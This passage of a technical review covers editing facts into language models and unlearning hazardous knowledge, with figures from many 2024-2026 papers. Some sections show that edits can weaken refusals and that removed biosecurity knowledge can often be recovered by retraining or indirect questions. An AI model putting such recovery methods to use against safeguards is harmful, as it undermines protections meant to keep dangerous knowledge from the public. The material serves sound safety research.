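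Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. Wikipedia text is probably a fair substitute for GPT-2 XL's own training data, but it is less clearly suitable for a chat model used mainly for discharge letters. The hospital could run its own letters through the model and add those keys to the estimate, which would protect the inputs that matter most to it.

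There is a little direct evidence that the match matters. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that generate text by filling in masked words, so their inputs in use are full of gaps. Estimating C from text with similar gaps instead of clean text raised the rate at which edits carried over to paraphrases by 2.6 percentage points. Both estimates used Wikipedia articles, so the gain came only from the form of the input, and the comparison did not test a change of subject matter.

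The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), editing methods commonly run 44 million tokens through a model, which can take tens of hours, but the calculation needs only about as many independent keys as each key has entries (6,400 for GPT-2 XL). Meeting that minimum guarantees that the calculation has an answer, but not that the sample is representative.

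### From one edit to thousands

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements they wrote. ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in 100 per cent of cases and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the correct answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. These figures are for one edit at a time. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

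Its successor, MEMIT, stores many facts together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stacked the new keys in a matrix K₁ and calculated

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to the weights, R holds the gaps between new and old values, and C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a number λ. ROME forces the new value in exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new and old associations, and a larger λ favours the old ones. It also spreads the change over several layers, six in the case of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The paper is frank about why it has to estimate C₀: "pretraining is opaque". After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7 per cent on the edited facts, while ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0.

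MEMIT still allows some interference with old knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to rule this out by confining edits to directions that the retained knowledge hardly uses. It represents that knowledge with a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, whose keys form a matrix K₀. Each eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ gives a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the sample uses that direction. The method keeps only the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 and uses a matrix P to project the edit Δ onto them. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero, ΔPK₀ would also be zero, and the edit would leave the layer's output unchanged for every sampled fact.

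In the two-entry example, a cut-off between 1 and 4 would discard the first direction, so the key (1, 0) would receive none of the change. With the wrong estimate, AlphaEdit would discard the second direction instead, and (1, 0) would receive the full change. The guarantee covers the sampled text and similar text. If a modifier samples the wrong text, the guarantee still holds strictly for that text but may not protect what they meant to preserve.

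After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 on the edited facts, while MEMIT scored 65.65. But even with AlphaEdit's projection, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.48 before the edits to 67.88 after them.

### The facts that should change too

When medical guidance changes the first-choice treatment from drug A to drug B, a model's other answers should change too, such as what a patient on the first-choice treatment should avoid. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called these further changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark for them. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, performed best.

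Some of the failures are predictable because ROME stores the new value under one subject. An edit to "the first choice for this condition is drug B" doesn't change the answer to "what is drug B the first choice for?", because the subject of that question is drug B. Meng and colleagues noted that changing the reverse statement takes a second edit. They also warned that an edited model makes up plausible detail around the new fact. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

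Newer methods have not closed the gap. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a large difference between performance on edited facts and performance on the facts that follow from them. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied long sequences of edits and let the models answer freely. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 69.49 per cent on the edited facts and 8.58 per cent on the facts that follow from them. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step.

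| Correct answers (%) | Edited fact | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR keeps the new facts as text, finds the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. It beat every method that changed the weights, but its answers were slower. It also handled fewer than half of the new facts' consequences, so part of the difficulty is in reasoning rather than editing.

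Ren and colleagues describe edited reasoning models that began with the new fact, reasoned their way back to the old one, and sometimes invented an explanation for the mismatch. *CRANE* (2026) reports the same conflict between old and new facts in models that reason about images. In that study, the methods that changed the weights deeply enough for an edit to carry over to new questions also destroyed the models' step-by-step reasoning format.

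### Realistic tests and long sequences

Much of the early optimism about editing came from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On average, 38.5 per cent of the edits worked, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier papers. Success rates ranged from 1.2 per cent for the worst method to 58.5 for ROME and 61.1 for a form of fine-tuning.

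Two practices in earlier tests explain most of the difference. Testers fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one wrong word could not lead to more, and they cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let edited versions of Llama-3-8b finish their replies, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent. Models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it, all of which a user such as a nurse would see.

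A hospital would also make more than one correction. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT damage neighbouring facts and lose earlier edits as new ones accumulate. In the more realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, after 1,000 edits made one after another with either method, none of the three models got more than 0.2 per cent of the edited answers right. MEMIT did better when all 1,000 edits were made in one batch, but accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. An organisation that applies its corrections together to the original weights should therefore lose less than one that edits every week.

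AlphaEdit lasts longer, but not indefinitely. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original scores at 2,000 edits, then tested beyond that number. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

| Model | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
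| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan cannot explain why GPT-J recovered and suspect it may be a measurement error. They also found incoherent text after editing, possibly because of a fault in the published code. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, AlphaEdit did no better than guessing even at 2,000 edits, probably because those models arrange or rescale their layers in ways the method does not allow for. Someone modifying a model can't assume that a method tested on Llama will work on another model family.

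Ren and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from changes along directions in a layer's output that normally carry almost no signal. A change that is small in absolute terms can overwhelm whatever the model encodes there, and repeated edits add up. They found that larger distortions of this kind were associated with worse retention of edits for ROME and MEMIT. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, so its decline may have another cause.

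The usual tests can miss the damage altogether. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of several methods and also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Three of five combinations of model and method did no better than guessing on MMLU but still scored 100 per cent on the edited facts. One of them was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B. Anand estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the damage worse.

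MEMIT seemed to do little damage to the same Qwen model, lowering its MMLU score only from 62.75 to 60.5 per cent. But Anand also asked about facts that nobody had edited, and supplied one correct, one outdated and one misleading document with each question. The unedited model answered 59.2 per cent correctly and the MEMIT version 45.4 per cent. A gently tuned LoRA adapter left the MMLU score unchanged but still lowered accuracy with documents to 47.1 per cent. Real searches rarely return such a bad mix of documents, so the everyday loss should be smaller. The result is still a concern for a hospital that edits some facts and relies on attached documents for the others.

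### Editing for safety

Correcting a dangerous falsehood is a safety use in itself, and it suits ROME because the falsehood has a subject. Harmful behaviour in general does not. Requests for help with violence or fraud share no name from which an editor could take a key, and *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) accordingly describes ROME and MEMIT as unsuited to the task. (Removing a whole domain of knowledge is a separate problem, which researchers call unlearning.)

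*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced an editing method called DINM. It takes a harmful request with a safe and an unsafe reply, finds the layer where the model's activations for the two replies differ most, and trains only that part of the model towards the safe reply. On Llama2-7B-Chat, DINM scored 96.02 per cent for detoxification success. The researchers checked for side effects on question answering and summarising in a model edited with a single test case, so those results cannot show what many such edits would do.

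DINM's choice of layer also raises doubt about how specific these edits are. Across 1,350 test cases, it chose layer 29 in 1,147 and layer 30 in another 182. If the chosen layer held the particular harmful content, the choice would probably vary more across so many kinds of request. A general mechanism late in the model that controls whether it complies or refuses would fit the pattern better. In that case, DINM is closer to a small amount of refusal training than to correcting a fact, and the hospital would need to check whether the edited model refuses harmless questions.

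Factual edits can also disrupt a model's refusals. Suresh and Hariharan tested models they had edited with AlphaEdit on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Llama3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The score combines both kinds of error, so the edited model may have answered more unsafe requests, refused more harmless ones, or both.

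## Can knowledge be removed without the data it came from?

Suppose the hospital wants to put its model on a public website to answer questions about infection control. The engineers want this version to know as little as possible about making pathogens more dangerous, so that it has little to reveal whatever a visitor types. Editing one association at a time won't achieve that, so they need unlearning, which trains a model until it no longer has certain knowledge or no longer reflects certain data. Most unlearning methods require examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep, and the hospital doesn't have the original training data for either.

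### The usual objective

A survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, gives the objective that most of these methods share. With simpler symbols, it is

J = a·L_forget + b·L_retain + c·(distance from the original weights)

and training looks for weights that make J small. L_forget is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_retain is small when it does well on the retain set. The last term is optional and discourages large changes. The numbers a, b and c set the balance. If the retained data are unavailable, as Xu and colleagues note, a method has to find a proxy for them or drop L_retain.

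The simplest choice of L_forget gives gradient ascent. Ordinary training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss ℓ, which makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent takes the same step backwards on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. It needs no retain set. But the loss has no ceiling, because a probability can always get closer to zero, so the steps stay large long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. They also disturb everything else that depends on the same weights. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, used gradient ascent to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1 to 27.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Asked which pigment makes plants green, the model replied with punctuation marks.

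Adding the retain term limits the damage. *FIT to Forget* (2026) applied 300 consecutive removal requests to Llama-2-7b-chat. After gradient ascent alone, the model scored 27.0 per cent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When gradient ascent was combined with ordinary training on a retain set, it scored 41.0 per cent on MMLU and 20.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 47.3 and 27.3 per cent for the reference model.

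Negative preference optimisation (NPO) tackles the missing ceiling directly. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original. NPO uses

L_forget = (2/β)·log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set, where β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, the multiplier is 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and 0.02 once it has a hundredth, so the push fades as the answer disappears. The only extra ingredient is a copy of the original model, which the hospital has. A fading push can still do harm on the way, however, and *CURaTE* (2026) lists NPO among the methods that add a loss on the retain set.

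RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations:

1. The modifier picks a layer and a random vector.
2. Training on forget text pushes the activations at that layer towards the random vector, so later layers receive something close to noise.
3. Training on retain text holds the activations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

In tests by Ling and colleagues, RMU lowered Zephyr's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7 to 28.6 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 56.5. Low scores like these show that the model no longer answers the questions, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone for good, since further training sometimes brings it back (relearning). RMU also depends heavily on its third step, for which the hospital has no original data.

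### Assembling a forget set

A benchmark normally supplies the forget set, the texts a model is meant to unlearn, but a modifier has to find one and often can't tell which of the developer's texts taught the model a given fact. A forget set can be a poor match for the knowledge to be removed, as in WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. WMDP pairs 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security with texts to unlearn (*OpenUnlearning*, 2025). *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) found at least one keyword from the correct answer somewhere in those texts for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

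Many of the matches were accidental. Of the five cybersecurity matches that Hu and colleagues read, one reflected shared knowledge. Another paired a question about a return address in a computer's memory with a text about network addresses. They estimate that the texts could have taught the model the answers to 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are a small sample, but the estimate fits their result that unlearning those texts lowered the score by only three to five points. RMU gets much larger reductions by disrupting the whole domain, including things the texts never covered. If the hospital collected papers on pathogens from the open web, it would face the same choice between unlearning only those papers and disrupting the whole domain.

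Some researchers let the model write its own forget set. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) has the model state what it knows about a subject as short linked facts, and then removes those facts. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares a forget set built without the training data with the real one, using a model that had learned about 20 fictitious authors from 400 question-and-answer pairs. The first attempt produced 757 pairs. Discarding those whose answers the model did not reliably reproduce left 300, which matched the real facts better. Without this filter, engineers would be training the model to forget things it never knew. A set built this way still covers only the subjects someone thought to ask about. For hazardous biology, the engineers would also have to produce a file of hazardous biology first.

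### WikiText in place of the retain set

The most common substitute for the retain set is WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. Ling and colleagues use it in their method, RA². This method resembles RMU but moves forget-text activations towards nearby activations from retain text instead of towards a random vector. When they switched off the part of the objective that uses WikiText to limit changes to the model, its MMLU score fell to 26.8 per cent.

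Someone modifying a model may not need much retain data. One experiment cut the retain set from 500 WikiText examples to 25, repeating the smaller sets more often to keep the total amount of training the same. It then tested the model on ordinary MMLU questions, MMLU questions with hazardous material inserted, and MMLU questions preceded by a WMDP question. A fourth test put a worrying biology cue before a harmless question. All four tests scored only the answer to the harmless question.

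| Retain examples | MMLU | Hazardous material inserted | After a WMDP question | After a biology cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

General-knowledge scores were almost the same with 25 examples as with 500, although they dipped at 250. Scores on subjects close to the removed one moved in both directions. The biology-cue scores are all multiples of 1/64, so that test probably has 64 questions, and the fall from 56.3 to 48.4 would then be five answers. The ten-point rise after a WMDP question is harder to put down to chance. It could mean that the smaller sets removed less of the hazardous knowledge, but the results for those sets don't include the removal scores needed to check this. Overall, the scores suggest that a few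 dozen examples may be enough to protect general knowledge, but not that they protect neighbouring subjects.

The hospital's website would handle subjects close to the removed knowledge. RMU left Zephyr's MMLU score almost intact, but when a WMDP question came first, accuracy on the harmless question was 29.5 per cent, compared with 55.9 for the original model. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the green pigment in plants, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface mentioning biosecurity. RA² did better, with 42.2 per cent after a WMDP question, but still lost about a quarter of the original accuracy. A visitor asking about cleaning up after an outbreak would use much of the vocabulary that triggers this failure.

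The usual tests rarely catch the loss of knowledge closely related to what was removed. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), benchmarks such as WMDP measure retention on material far in meaning from what was removed. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) points to an underlying problem, that nobody can list everything a model should keep. In practice, how far the forgetting spreads depends on the retain set, the examples chosen to represent what the model should keep.

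A better substitute therefore includes close neighbours of the forgotten subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines WikiText with related but harmless text, such as ordinary academic papers when the target is hazardous science. It then confines the change to directions that this mixture hardly uses, as AlphaEdit does for facts, and like AlphaEdit it protects only what the sample represents. The restriction can also block the removal. If the forget text uses only directions that the retained text also uses, the method can't change how the model handles it. The change sits in a removable adapter, so it wouldn't protect the model if the hospital published the files.

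### Doing without a retain set

SHRED avoids the retain set by finding things to preserve inside the forget set. A sentence such as "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951" contains a fact about a fictitious author, but also a good deal of ordinary English. The method tries to remove the first and leave the second, in four stages:

1. The original model reads each forget text and records how probable it found every token, given the tokens before. SHRED skips the opening tokens, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, because low probabilities there only reflect a lack of context.
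2. It sorts the remaining positions by probability. The lowest fraction, by default half, become forget positions. These tend to hold names, dates and technical terms. The other half, mostly grammar and common phrases, serve as the retain set.
3. It writes a target for each position. At a forget position, the target is the model's own list of likely next tokens with the memorised one struck out and the rest scaled up. If the model had given "June" a probability of 0.6 and "March" and "August" 0.2 each, the target would be 0 for "June" and 0.5 for each of the others. A stronger variant also strikes out the other leading candidates, to cover paraphrases. At every other position the target is the original prediction.
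4. It trains a copy of the model to match all the targets together.

Training a model on its own predictions in this way is called self-distillation, and people also use it to preserve abilities during other kinds of training. After SHRED, the model gave Majumdar's birthday as March 25, 1951. This counts as success because a model never trained on the fact would also have guessed, though the hospital might prefer a model that answers "I don't know."

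Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives some of their results on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores within a row are comparable, but different benchmarks use different measures.

| Material removed | Memory of it: before | Retrained | SHRED | Other knowledge: before | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles (MUSE) | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
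| Harry Potter chapters (MUSE) | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| Facts about entities (Hubble) | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.801 | none | 0.277 | 0.635 | none | 0.565 |

SHRED comes very close to models retrained without the material on measures of forgetting. It also compares well with methods that have a retain set, several of which either forgot much less or damaged the model far more. But the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell by about 30 per cent on the news benchmark and 22 per cent on the books benchmark. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, the probability of correct answers about the authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Knowledge of real authors and world facts improved there, probably because fine-tuning on invented authors had suppressed it.

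A modifier with a small budget can store the optimiser's running totals in 8 bits, which halved memory use without reducing quality. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights left the model about eight points worse on general usefulness at a similar level of forgetting. The modifier also has to tune the choice of variant and the fraction of positions to forget, so someone still has to build a test of what the model should keep, even if training uses no retain set.

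### Estimating what the missing data would have said

For simple models, there is a more exact approach. If a classifier has weights w, a good approximation to retraining without the forget set is

w_new = w + H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss on all the other data curves as the weights change. For a squared loss the step is exact. Like the C that editing methods need, H is a statistic of data the modifier doesn't have.

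In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) estimate H from the forget set and the trained model. They repeatedly shift the weights by small random amounts and measure how much the loss on the forget set changes. They assume that the loss on the missing data would have changed by about as much, and find the H that best fits the measurements. They tested this on linear image classifiers and on a ResNet-18 image network whose last few layers they replaced with a linear approximation.

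| Share of CIFAR-10 images removed | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, estimated H |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 73% |
| 10% | 72% | 70% |
| 15% | 73% | 59% |

The method doesn't carry over to the hospital's problem. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. The central assumption would also be weaker, because Ahmed and colleagues chose the images to forget at random. Those images therefore resembled the ones that remained, whereas texts on enhancing pathogens differ by design from the rest of a training corpus.

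### Why retrain equivalence is out of reach

These classifier results have a clear yardstick, the retrained model. For language models, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the same standard as follows. Take m test inputs, measure the squared distance between the two models' predictions on each, and average:

d = (1/m)·Σ‖prediction of unlearned model − prediction of retrained model‖²

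Unlearning achieves retrain equivalence if the resulting model differs by no more than a chosen tolerance from one retrained without the forget set, the data to be removed. Yu and colleagues study local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Developers train models in stages, and two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, gradient ascent makes two such models diverge, so it can't make both match the same retrained model.

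One example is enough to see why. Let a linear model predict xᵀθ, and let the forget set be a single input x of length 1 with answer y. The loss is (xᵀθ − y)², and a step of gradient ascent is

θ ← θ + 2η(xᵀθ − y)x

Apply this step to both models and subtract. The answer y cancels, and the gap Δ between their weights follows

Δ ← Δ + 2η(xᵀΔ)x

With a step size η of 0.05, the part of the gap that lies along x grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, while the rest stays the same. After 25 steps, that part has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8. If the two models' predictions for x initially differed by 0.02, they now differ by about 0.22. Suppose equivalence requires each prediction to be within 0.1 of the retrained model's, which corresponds to ε = 0.01. Two predictions that meet this condition can be at most 0.2 apart, so at least one of the models fails it. Someone running the procedure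 without knowing the training order can't tell which.

The general proof covers linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, trained in two stages. Language models aren't linear, and people usually stop gradient ascent before exponential growth matters. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four copies of each model on instruction-following, facts about fictitious authors, maths and refusals, changing where the refusals came in the training order for each copy. Then they unlearned the refusal data with gradient ascent, NPO and its variant SimNPO. They chose refusals only to show the effect of training history.

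| Position of the unlearned stage | Forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | Forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Change in maths accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | −7.5 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | +0.7 |

Forgetting here means the drop in the average log probability of the unlearned replies. The same procedure on the same data caused five times as much forgetting in one Llama model as in another, and either spared or badly damaged a Qwen model's maths ability. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the unlearned training stage had come last; both exceptions were Qwen models under SimNPO. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-3B, order also affected whether training against one phrasing of an unwanted reply suppressed a paraphrase. It did so under two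 of six orderings and left the paraphrase intact under the other four.

A modifier seldom knows the order of a developer's training stages, so published results for one model are a poor guide to what a local method will do to another. The theorem does not cover methods that use information from the retain set, methods that prepare for removal during training (which a modifier arrives too late to use), or certified procedures that assume more access to the model or its data. RMU and the versions of NPO with a retain term also fall outside the theorem, but this doesn't show that they achieve retrain equivalence, and using WikiText as the retain set provides only rough information about what the retrained model would have learned. SHRED is local by the definition, but the proof and experiments don't cover it.

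Xu and colleagues set out a more practical standard. Whoever requests the removal sets limits in advance on how much of the target may remain, how much general ability may fall and how much unrelated behaviour may change. The model passes only if it stays within every limit in every required test. The hospital could apply this standard without a retrained model for comparison.

### Benchmarks that remove what they have just added

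Much of the evidence for unlearning comes from facts that researchers first put into the model themselves. With TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on information about 200 invented authors and then try to remove some of it. This makes it easy to know exactly what the model learned and to train a comparison model without it. But *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and MUSE test only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, which may be much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. *SoK* (2025) adds that fine-tuned models tend to forget what they learned recently whenever they are trained on something else, so part of the apparent success may have little to do with the unlearning method.

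In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the removal of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that handle both images and text. They matched real faces and landmarks with invented ones, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the invented ones. Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The same pattern held, less strongly, on average across eight methods. The experiments used LoRA both to add and to remove knowledge, so training all the weights might give a different result.

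Fine-tuning moves a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, so subtracting Δ removes the new facts without any loss relative to θ₀. Gradient ascent on recently learned facts roughly retraces that path. There is no earlier θ₀ to return to for pretrained knowledge. Chew and colleagues also prove that removing pretrained knowledge means losing some other knowledge, but only by assuming a penalty that grows with the square of the weights' distance from θ₀. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and the proof relies heavily on it.

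If the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient letters and one patient later asks for theirs to be removed, it doesn't need an unlearning method. As long as it kept the weights it downloaded and its dataset, it can repeat the fine-tuning from those weights without that letter. Apart from the randomness of training, the result meets retrain equivalence for the hospital's data.

None of the nine methods that Chew and colleagues tested worked well at removing what models had learned in pretraining about real people, landmarks, cars and fruit. Gradient ascent with a retain term cut LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about the targets from 74.9 to 4.3 per cent, but accuracy on things it should have kept also fell, from 72.3 to 48.5 per cent. RMU cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the target image questions from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent with little loss elsewhere, but when the questions named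 the target instead of showing a picture, the model still answered 83.9 per cent correctly, down from 86.3.

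## Does removed knowledge stay removed?

A model that fails questions about pathogens may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it without using it. The difference matters less while visitors to the hospital's website can only type questions, but it matters a lot if the hospital later fine-tunes the unlearned model on its own leaflets, compresses it to run on a cheaper machine, or gives the file to another hospital.

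### Telling absence from suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and a model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

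I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I (mutual information) measures how much one tells you about the other. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Deeb and Roger test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights by using a set of facts that don't follow from one another. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four-fifths, and ask it about the remaining fifth. The retraining encourages the model to answer that kind of question again, but it can't teach the held-back facts, so if the model answers those questions correctly, the facts were still in its weights.

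The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent plus a retain term, and training on wrong answers. The target facts came from pretraining and included the dates of twentieth-century events and material from a filtered version of WMDP. Unlearning had only suppressed most of the knowledge. Among unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained knowledge, the retrained versions reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

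A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence about whether they were removed, because another method might succeed, or the model might be too damaged to answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on hazardous-knowledge questions. Some others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

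Tests can also overstate recovery. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, point out that some tests add substantial new information to the model. The method in *BLADE* (2026) leaked almost nothing about TOFU's fictitious authors, scoring 0.01 compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for seven other methods, but its result worsened after one round of fine-tuning on the forget set. Since the forget set contains the answers, the model may have learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts held back from the fine-tuning.

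Multiple-choice scores are another source of error. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, classed only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers as genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. A 27-point gain on a test therefore probably overstates how much usable knowledge a model has regained.

### Indirect questions and neighbouring material

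A user can sometimes recover a removed fact without retraining the model, by asking a question whose answer depends on that fact. If a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, a user might ask on which continent he held citizenship. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in six such logical forms and tested three models on them. They measured forgetting as 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before), so 100 per cent means that the model answered no questions correctly after unlearning. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

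| Forgetting (%) | Direct question | Chain of facts | Reasoning back from a negative | Eliminating alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |

NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions but much less so on two of the indirect forms. With RMU, forgetting is far greater on elimination questions than on direct ones, so no single form of question is always the hardest test. Some of the variation may have little to do with the removed fact, because a model can fail an indirect question when unlearning has damaged its reasoning, and it may be able to answer an elimination question from the alternatives alone.

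The usual metrics can also miss material close to the forget set. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such material by simulating light training on the forget set and collecting text that became more probable. They then altered this text to make it less like the original sentences. After applying NPO or RMU to unlearn the forget set, they scored both the forget set and the related text on seven standard metrics. The tests covered three models and used a fantasy novel, toxic comments and texts related to biological weapons. In 61.1 per cent of the scenarios, average scores on the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the related text usually appeared less forgotten. A model could score as having unlearned a novel while its scores on fan fiction based on that novel showed no notable change.

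Whether that is a failure depends on why the knowledge was removed. A publisher who wants one book removed may not mind what the model learned about its characters elsewhere. The hospital wants to remove a whole subject, so a good removal score on the papers it happened to collect isn't enough.

### Harmless training and the form of a sentence

Fine-tuning on innocuous text can bring removed knowledge back, which researchers call benign relearning. On an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on the same topic as the removed material restored the most knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best result from any point in training, most of the difference between datasets disappeared. In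 a test on Harry Potter trivia, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To check, they made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's fictitious authors and then asked for those authors' full names. One retraining set contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of entirely different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. They measured the resemblance between two sentences as

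similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

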